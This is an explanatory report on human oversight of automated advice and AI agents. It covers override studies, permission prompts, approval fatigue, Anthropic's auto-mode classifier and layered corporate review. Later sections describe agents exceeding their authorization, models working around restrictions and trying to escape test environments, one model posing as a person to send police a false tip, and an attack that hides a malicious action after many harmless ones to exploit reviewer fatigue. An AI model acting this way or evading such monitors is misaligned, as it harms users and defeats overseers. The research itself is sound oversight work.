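*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) comes closer to the question of whether people should have to justify overriding an AI system. It reports an experiment in a data science course at a US university. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing educational data, then received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, a language model. The researchers had arranged for four of the suggestions to be bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted a possible result, and one suggested a structure unsuited to a proposal.

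The comparison covered 129 students. One group simply accepted or rejected each suggestion. The other also had to write down a reason every time, whether they accepted or rejected it. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%. For an average student with eight suggestions, that works out as follows:

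| Decision | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions rejected, of 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Sound suggestions rejected, of 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Correct decisions, of 8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

Rejecting the AI's advice counts as an override here. Students who had to give reasons made more overrides, and about 81% of their overrides were right, compared with 65% in the other group. In this experiment, requiring reasons led to more good overrides and slightly fewer bad ones.

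The written reasons were often poor. Tao and colleagues found that many students had engaged with the task superficially or lacked the knowledge to spot a flaw. Having to write a reason apparently made them look again, even when the reason was of little use. If that is right, an organization could benefit from asking for reasons without employing anybody to read them, though the benefit might end once staff noticed that nobody did. A supervisor who used such reasons to decide whose overrides to accept would be relying on weak evidence.

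The result depends on the students having to explain agreement as well as disagreement. In the antibiotic trial, only clinicians who departed from the guideline had to write anything, which made agreeing the easier choice. Under Tao's rule, both answers take the same effort. The students also faced no real danger and took part only once, and half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than most working systems would produce.

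Some other ways of slowing people down are less selective. In a face-matching experiment, researchers delayed the AI's advice and showed it only in some cases. People then followed less of its bad advice, but also less of its good advice.

Whether a one-sided rule does harm depends on how good people's overrides are. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected, so participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to make their overrides worthwhile. They decided correctly in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on how the researchers presented the advice, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed it. The better presentations helped because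 people followed correct advice more often. The researchers detected no change in how often people corrected the AI's errors.

Almost any rule that reduced overriding would have improved decisions in that experiment, even one that discouraged good and bad overrides equally. The same rule would have worsened decisions among the best tenth of the bail judges, whose overrides beat the algorithm. So if an organization requires reasons only for overrides and its accuracy then rises, this does not show that giving reasons made staff think more carefully. Accuracy may have risen only because staff had been overriding too much and now did so less.

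### When the software refuses

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stricter rule, under which the software blocked a doctor's order. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the university's hospital already telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to either the usual telephone calls or a "nearly hard-stop" alert.

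The alert warned that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, and the order did not go through. To get around the alert, the clinician had to either telephone the pharmacy or state in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

A pharmacist could be involved in either group. With the telephone calls, the order stood unless the pharmacist persuaded the clinician to withdraw it, whereas the block held the order until the clinician contacted the pharmacy. The first arrangement resembles the Navy's command by negation, and the second resembles the prior approval that nuclear plants require.

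With the block in place, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of 194 alerts, which was the response the researchers wanted. In the control group, the same was true after 13.5% of the 148 occasions on which the software would have shown an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily. Clinicians may have stopped taking the alert seriously, or most of the careless orders may have disappeared by then, leaving those placed for a good reason.

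Meanwhile, four patients in the group with the block had received drugs they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Another waited one day for warfarin, and the fourth waited three. The alert's text explained how to get an exception for the antibiotic but offered none for warfarin, which may have contributed to the warfarin delays. The university's review board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert it considered obviously useful, but it ended the trial early because of these four cases. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, none of the four patients was harmed.

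Among the 8,826 prescriptions, only 52 patients in that group had set off the alert. The block delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of them, or about one in 13. The researchers' measure of success could also have hidden such cases. If a clinician met the block and gave up on a drug the patient needed, that would have counted as a desired response, because the clinician did not reorder within ten minutes.

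Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block's benefits outweighed its harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. The board knew of four delayed treatments but not how much bleeding the block might have prevented. In the acceptance rule set out earlier, c, the burden of a review, turned out to be much larger than a few minutes of a pharmacist's time. A hospital could reduce that burden by making exceptions quick to get, or by letting the order through and having a pharmacist follow it up within the hour. The second option would work for a drug that takes days to cause bleeding, but not for one that could kill a patient at the first dose.

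### An order from a doctor on the telephone

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues (1966) describe the best-known experiment on whether rank stops people from voicing doubts, which took place on 22 hospital wards in the United States. A man the nurse had never met telephoned the ward in the evening, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would arrive in about ten minutes and sign the order then. The label on the box listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital policy did not allow doctors to order medication by telephone. The capsules contained a harmless sugar.

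Of the 22 nurses, 21 prepared the dose and set off to give it before an observer stopped them. About half said afterwards that they had noticed the dose was too high. Hofling and colleagues had also asked 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students what they would do in the same situation. Ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would not give the drug. People seem to expect more courage of themselves than they show, so interviews and surveys about speaking up to a superior may be very misleading.

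Refusing would have had little downside, because the doctor was supposedly ten minutes away and the nurse could have waited for him to sign the order. A refusal would also have been easy to reverse, but almost nobody refused.

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson (1977) got nearly the opposite result. *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* reports that only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to carry out a telephoned order for too much Valium. The gap between 21 of 22 and 2 of 18 is far too large to be due to chance, even with such small samples. But Rank and Jacobson had changed several conditions at once. The nurses knew Valium well, whereas Hofling's team had made up the name Astroten. The caller used the name of a real doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues before deciding.

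Knowing the drug probably made a large difference. A nurse who knows what an overdose of Valium does has her own evidence and can object to the dose without seeming to question the doctor's general competence, while one who has never heard of the drug has only a printed label to set against the doctor's word. The sepsis nurses at Duke similarly prepared for calls to senior physicians by reading the patient's chart. Talking to colleagues may also have helped, because a nurse who hears someone else say the dose is wrong no longer has to rely only on her own doubt. Nursing also changed between the 1960s and the late 1970s, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the design.

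Neither experiment isolates the effect of rank, because every caller claimed to be a doctor. If most nurses would also have obeyed a fellow nurse reading out a treatment plan, Hofling's result reflects trust in a confident voice on a busy evening rather than obedience to a superior. Both experiments also tested instructions from people, so they apply to automated systems mainly where a superior has already endorsed the system's recommendation and overriding it means contradicting the superior.

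People may even treat an algorithm as if it held a rank of its own. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, note that researchers have usually attributed overreliance on algorithms to people's confidence in the algorithm's superior judgment or their wish to save attention. They propose a third explanation, that people give way because their workplace treats the algorithm as legitimate and going against it feels like breaking a norm. They explored this idea in four studies based on research into social conformity. If it is correct, telling staff how often a system is wrong would not be enough, since some of them already know. A manager might do more by occasionally disagreeing with the system openly.

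### Trust passed between teammates

The experiments so far deal with one person's response to a machine, a rule or a superior. Guo, Yang and Shi studied how one person's trust in a machine affects another's. Their trust inference and propagation (TIP) model is meant to describe how people's trust actually changes, whereas subjective logic deals with how much trust they ought to have.

The model gives each person a running total of good experiences with a machine, g, and one of bad experiences, b. (Guo and colleagues write α and β.) Expected trust is the good share of the total, g / (g + b), so it lies between 0 and 1. Two equations update the totals. The first applies when a person has worked with the machine directly:

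new g = old g + s × (share of the machine's choices that were correct)

new b = old b + f × (share that were wrong)

The numbers s and f measure how strongly this person reacts to success and to failure. Someone with a large f loses trust quickly after a mistake.

The second equation applies when the person has not used the machine but hears from a teammate who has. It compares the teammate's reported trust with the person's own latest trust. If the teammate's is higher, the good total rises:

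new g = old g + s′ × (trust in the teammate) × (teammate's trust in the machine − own trust in the machine)

If the teammate's trust is lower, the bad total rises by the corresponding amount, with its own sensitivity, f′. Trust in the teammate works like the discount in subjective logic, since a report from someone the person does not trust at all changes nothing.

Suppose Maya starts with g = 6 and b = 4, so her trust in a drone is 0.60. In her first session with it, the drone makes 9 correct choices out of 10. If s and f are both 2, her good total rises by 1.8 to 7.8 and her bad total by 0.2 to 4.2. Her trust is now 7.8 / 12, or 0.65. In the next session, Tom uses the drone and tells her that his trust in it is 0.90. Maya's trust in Tom is 0.80, and s′ is 2. The gap between their trust in the drone is 0.25, so her good total rises by 2 × 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.4, and her trust rises to 8.2 /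 12.4, or 0.66. If Tom had instead reported a trust of 0.40, and f′ were also 2, her bad total would have risen by 0.4 and her trust would have fallen to 0.63.

The second equation has two odd consequences. If Tom reports the same level of trust as Maya's, neither total changes, although a colleague who independently reached the same view should make her more certain of it. And if Tom repeats his 0.90 every session without learning anything new, her trust rises a little each time. This double counting, described earlier, would be a flaw in a guide to how people should form opinions, but it may be realistic as a description of how they do.

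Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people, who searched for threats with two simulated drones. For each location, a participant saw four views and had three seconds to choose "Danger" or "Clear", while a drone highlighted any threat it had detected. One drone was 90% accurate and the other 60%, and the participants had to discover this for themselves. Each pair completed 15 sessions of 10 locations, and the computer randomly assigned the drones in each session. After each session, the participants rated the drone they had just used, told each other their ratings, and then rated the other drone and each other.

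The researchers fitted the model to each person's ratings and compared it with a version that left out the second equation, which covers the teammate's reports. On the scale from 0 to 1, the full model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. The version without the reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. People's trust in a drone evidently changed when a teammate told them about it, even if they had not just used it themselves.

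The size of the improvement deserves less weight. The full model has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, and the simpler version has four. Having more of them generally improves the fit to the same data, and each set had only 16 ratings to fit. A stricter test would have fitted the model to the first ten sessions and then predicted the last five. The simpler version was also easy to beat, because it left a person's trust unchanged whenever the teammate had the drone. Participants rated the other drone just after seeing their teammate's score for it, which may have encouraged them to move towards that score.

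The setting also differed from an organization in ways that probably made trust easier to pass on. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, and the participants had good reason to, since their bonus of up to $10 depended on the pair's performance. They were equals, and both sometimes used both drones, so each could check the other's reports. A security director who hears from a manager that the night shift is reliable may have no experience of that shift, and the manager may prefer not to admit a problem. The experiment therefore supports the idea that trust spreads between colleagues, but it does not test whether trust passes through several levels of management or whether the people who end up being trusted deserve it.

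Larger teams also need a way to combine many people's opinions of the same machine. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, simulated search teams of up to 10 people and 10 robots. Using trust to assign tasks generally helped the largest teams more than the small ones. The people were simulated too, so this is evidence about methods of allocating tasks rather than about human behaviour. In the proposed trust model, a team's trust in a robot is the plain average of its members' trust, with no extra weight for rank or experience.

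Averaging a team's opinions protects it from a senior member's mistaken view, but it can also hide the opinion of the one person who knows something the others don't. If nine people trust a robot at 0.9 because they have never seen it fail, and a tenth trusts it at 0.2 because she has, the team's average is 0.83. To give her opinion more weight, the others would need to know that she had seen something they had not, so somebody would have to ask for her reasons.

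## How people approve or stop the actions of AI agents

Most of the systems described so far warn or advise people, who then act. An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions itself, such as running commands, to carry out tasks with limited supervision. The most common way to supervise one is the *permission prompt*, where the agent proposes an action and the software pauses until a person approves or refuses it.

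### Approving is dismissing

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. The prompt is a kind of alert. Approving the action amounts to dismissing the alert, because the user has decided that nothing is wrong, while refusing stops the action.

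The decisions that people don't explain are therefore nearly always approvals, which take one keystroke. As with other dismissals, a mistaken approval can easily go unnoticed, for example if the agent deletes a database that nobody needs until later.

A permission prompt is weaker evidence of trouble than most alerts. A heart monitor sounds when it measures something unusual, but Claude Code's manual mode shows a prompt because the action belongs to a certain category, and nearly all actions in that category are harmless. The person answering often also set the task and wants it finished.

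Some approval prompts leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code is in that file.

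*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who remembers the instruction and knows how the agent made the file would see the problem.

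In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. Those who saw the same facts organized around the consequence of the action approved 24%, though chance could explain the difference between 32.5% and 24%. This last group also refused slightly more harmless requests than the group with the conventional prompt (14% compared with 8%) and took about twice as long over each decision.

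A person can spend half a minute on each of 12 requests, but not on each of hundreds. People who must approve many proposed actions one by one can develop *approval fatigue*, a decline in attention like the alarm fatigue of nurses. One programmer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered their survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

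### More freedom and more interruptions

Users of Claude Code can also let it run without prompts and interrupt it if they see something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750. Interruptions rose too, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

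Anthropic thinks experienced users now focus their attention better when they supervise AI agents, letting harmless steps pass and intervening when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

The same figures could also mean less supervision. Someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start.

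The reasons for interrupting only modestly support Anthropic's reading. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but if the proportions are the same for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or add context in only about 3 of every 100 turns.

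The number of interventions can also fall while results improve. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. As with override rates in hospitals and courts, the count doesn't show whether people intervened at the right moments. Judging that would require knowing how many harmful actions each group of users stopped and how many it let through.

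### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It explains why a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, would replace most permission prompts.

Users approved 97% of prompts. This alone proves little, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they are willing to disagree with it. But people can reject a plan over taste, and a plan is easier to understand than a command.

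About 62% of users had also stopped prompts from appearing, either by switching off permission checks at some point or by clicking "don't ask again" for a type of command. They had dismissed later requests before seeing them, like the security analyst who writes an exception into a detection rule.

To find out what people do when a prompt is dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test measured. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic's totals give the following breakdown:

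| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

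Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

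The setting was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and someone who assumes a test environment is disposable might approve a deletion they would refuse at work. People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions.

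Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of their prompts should have been refused. The unwanted actions were also milder, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment therefore does not measure how vigilant people are in general. People probably do much worse when danger is rare and prompts are hard to read, as is normal for programmers.

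### Harm with and without the classifier

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among those with the classifier, 2.4% did.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more trivial problems in sessions with the classifier, a smaller share of those flagged sessions would involve serious harm, even if serious harm was equally common overall. Another AI model graded the harm, and all the sessions came from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

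Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and customers get more work from an agent that rarely stops. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's site, that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval does not make people safe. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

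The flaws in the experiment do not easily explain the classifier's large advantage over a tired tester, but its advantage over a careful owner is much less certain. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorized. Some of those actions were collected because an employee had refused them. The account also says that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

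### How the classifier reviews, and when it stops

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent's arguments could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. When its engineers included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's request. The classifier therefore differs from a supervisor who asks an analyst to justify a closed alert.

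The version in that account worked in two stages. A quick filter missed 6.6% of the 52 unauthorized actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage re-examined only the flagged actions, which cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Adding a tier of review in a security operations centre also reduces false alarms and increases misses.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, automatic review resumes if the user then approves the action. If no one is present to ask, the action does not go ahead and the agent continues without it.

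A user who gets this prompt has more reason to be careful than one clicking through hundreds of routine requests, because the classifier has just blocked the agent several times. But according to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. That may be true, and a user who has read it will be inclined to approve. However, an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden also causes repeated blocks, and a single approval with no explanation lets it continue.

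Such interruptions may be rare enough that people take them seriously. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. But when interruptions are rare, people may also come to assume that an action is safe because the classifier didn't block it, which is automation bias.

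Some users choose when to supervise an agent more closely. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses the classifier but checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends manual checks for high-stakes changes. If many experienced users do the same, Anthropic is right that their supervision is better aimed, but this example comes from Anthropic's own marketing.

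### When asking more often makes oversight worse

Each request for approval gives a reviewer a chance to catch a problem, but approval fatigue leaves them with less attention for later requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this tradeoff with 125 actions that a programming agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scored each action for risk, and the software sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer.

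The reviewer catches everything up to a fixed capacity. Each review beyond it lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until the chance reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is down to 20% after 65 reviews. Turan then varied how many actions the software sent:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
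|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything for review was less safe than sending about two thirds or three quarters of it. Under the earlier acceptance rule, the mistakes that a review causes in later reviews count against it.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by placing one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews, 44 of them arrive first. The malicious action is then the 45th review, 20 over capacity, and the reviewer misses it 40% of the time. If the software sends 26% of harmless actions, 13 arrive first, and the malicious action is the 14th review, which is within the reviewer's capacity.

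These results come from a simulation, and Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The simulated reviewer never rests and makes no mistakes when fresh. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that people refuse less as prompts accumulate, but its testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even near the start. The simulation is therefore a good reason to test whether fewer prompts would be safer, but its percentages are not reliable enough to guide settings.

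### Finding out who approves well

None of this research measures how well any one person decides which actions to approve. Anthropic's testers each faced one dangerous command, so a tester who refused it may have been careful or lucky. Yan's participants each faced only seven bad requests, and Hossain's only six. The figures on experienced users are grouped by number of sessions, which reflects experience more than the quality of past decisions.

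Asking people how well they review would not help much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents on several tasks. They were about equally confident on every task, but found a much larger share of the defects on some tasks than on others.

Claude Code can already log whether each action was accepted or rejected, and whether a user or a standing rule decided. Anthropic's monitoring documentation explains how to send these records to the employer, along with the user's identity, the time spent waiting for a decision and, if the employer chooses, details of the action. An employer could use these records to rank programmers by how often and how fast they approve actions, but a programmer who approves 99% of prompts in two seconds each may be careless or have been given very safe work.

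To measure skill, the employer or vendor would also have to record what each prompt showed and what happened afterwards, such as whether a colleague had to undo the change. Someone would need to review samples of both approvals and refusals without knowing who made them. If they reviewed only approvals, a person who refused everything would look skilled because they never let a dangerous action through. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, separately measures how well an overseer distinguishes flawed work from sound work and how readily it rejects work in general. Applying the same method to Hossain's totals suggests that people with the best screen became both better at telling requests apart and more willing to refuse them.

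The reviewers would also need an agreed standard. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe, so the same programmer could look reckless or sensible depending on the reviewer.

Planted tests are easier to arrange here than in a hospital, because the software can display a dangerous command without running it. At one a day, a programmer would see 30 in six working weeks. That is too few to prove that someone is excellent, but enough to distinguish a person who catches 25 from one who catches 4. The employer would also have to plant harmless commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes a folder of packages the software can download again. Otherwise, programmers could get a perfect score by refusing anything that looked unusual.

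## Layered oversight of AI agents in companies and AI laboratories

A programmer who approves an agent's commands is seldom the only check on it. Her employer may limit what she can approve, a second AI model may review each command, a colleague may read the finished code, and a central team may watch for anything alarming. This structure resembles the tiers of a security operations centre, and in both cases the protection depends on whether each layer actually examines what the layer below has let through.

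### Whose decision is final

The person running the agent makes the final decision on most of the actions that the software requests approval for. Claude Code can log that she approved an action, but it does not prompt her for a reason.

If a reviewing model is switched on, the person overseeing the agent can overrule it when the software sends her the decision after repeated blocks. When the model allows an action, nobody else sees the action before it runs, so the model's decision is final in practice.

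Companies divide the work between people and models in different ways. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who built his own reviewing tool before Anthropic released one. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through the messaging service Slack. He now uses Anthropic's classifier for all the code he writes, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code, he checks each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Both men want to decide for themselves when an action reaches someone else, which makes sense because a sent message is hard to take back.

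Administrators can prohibit some of an AI agent's commands in advance. In Claude Code, an employer can distribute managed settings that take precedence over the user's own, so a command can be blocked even if the user would have approved it. Engineers at Nuro use settings to deny the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. These rules stay equally effective however many commands the agent runs, but they don't take circumstances into account.

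Teams that handle Garner Health's core intellectual property learned to make the classifier more or less permissive by adjusting its instructions. A team that makes its own classifier more permissive accepts many future actions without seeing them, much as a security analyst does by writing an exception into a detection rule. The team should explain such a change to somebody outside the team, even if it doesn't have to explain approving a single command.

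Some limits on an agent come from the company that makes it. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to ask for confirmation before taking actions with real consequences and to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI also designed it to decline certain high-risk tasks, whatever the user wanted.

A senior colleague usually reviews the finished code rather than the agent's individual actions. Here too, refusing takes more explanation than accepting. GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, requires a comment from reviewers who request changes but not from those who approve.

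AI laboratories add a central layer of oversight for their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the sailor's stop on the flight deck, this one takes effect before it gets human attention.

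| Layer | Whose decision is final | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Person running the agent | The user, within the limits her employer and the vendor set | Not required |
| Reviewing model | The model for actions it allows; the user after repeated blocks | Given to the agent for a block |
| Administrator | The administrator, over the user | Not required for each action |
| Senior colleague | The colleague, where approval is mandatory | Often required only for a refusal |
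| Central safety team | The classifier at first, then the people it alerts | The flagged attempt goes to a person |

### What Amazon did and did not require

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, summarizes the report, which drew on internal emails and briefing notes about outages on Amazon's shopping site. This would have been an unusually clear case of an organization using rank to decide whose judgment to accept.

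Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the outages involved such a tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A review rule limited to AI-written code would have missed the mistake, because the engineer was acting on the tool's advice, not using code it had written.

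Amazon did add some checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. He also acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. NDTV describes a 90-day policy covering about 335 systems that can directly affect customers.

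These accounts are compatible if the new checks applied to every change to those systems, however the engineer had produced it. Or managers may have planned the senior sign-off and then dropped it. Either way, the public evidence does not establish that Amazon required junior engineers to get senior approval for AI-assisted code.

An earlier change at Amazon is better documented. In February 2026, Amazon announced mandatory peer review for access to its live production systems after an outage the previous December. The *Financial Times* had blamed an AI agent for the outage, while Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access rights. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The reviewer could therefore be just as junior as the engineer requesting access. And if an agent works with its user's access, a colleague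 may review that access once and thereby accept everything the agent does with it.

### Eighty-one days to tell the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. According to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), the model posed as a person who might have information. The tip was marked as spam.

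Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Two days later, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of the cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

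The dates do not show how much of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. If most of them did, the company needed better detection. If somebody noticed early, it needed a faster way to reach whoever could decide to call the police. A reporting deadline like the one for nuclear plants would help only in the second case, because people cannot report an action they have not noticed.

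The central classifier described above might not have helped either. It checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, but this model's task involved real webpages from the start.

### Signs that a reviewer has stopped reviewing

Companies that sell AI agents acknowledge that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. In replies to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. An employer would still need to know whether the person reviewing those actions is paying attention.

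Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several signs to watch for:

- The reviewer spends less and less time on each request but approves the same share.
- Review time does not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often as time goes on.
- The reviewer does not ask for more information when the stakes rise.

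Faster reviews and fewer disagreements can have innocent explanations, since a programmer may have learned what to look for and the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to test the reviewer directly. An employer could respond to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may adjust their behavior to suit the measure. For instance, if an employer tracks review time, a reviewer could leave the window open longer.

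They also argue more broadly that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, because people who delegate work get less practice at it and become worse at noticing when the agent does it badly. This is plausible, but this is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots, or from developers' accounts of their own experience. It does not track the same reviewers over several years to see whether they catch fewer errors.

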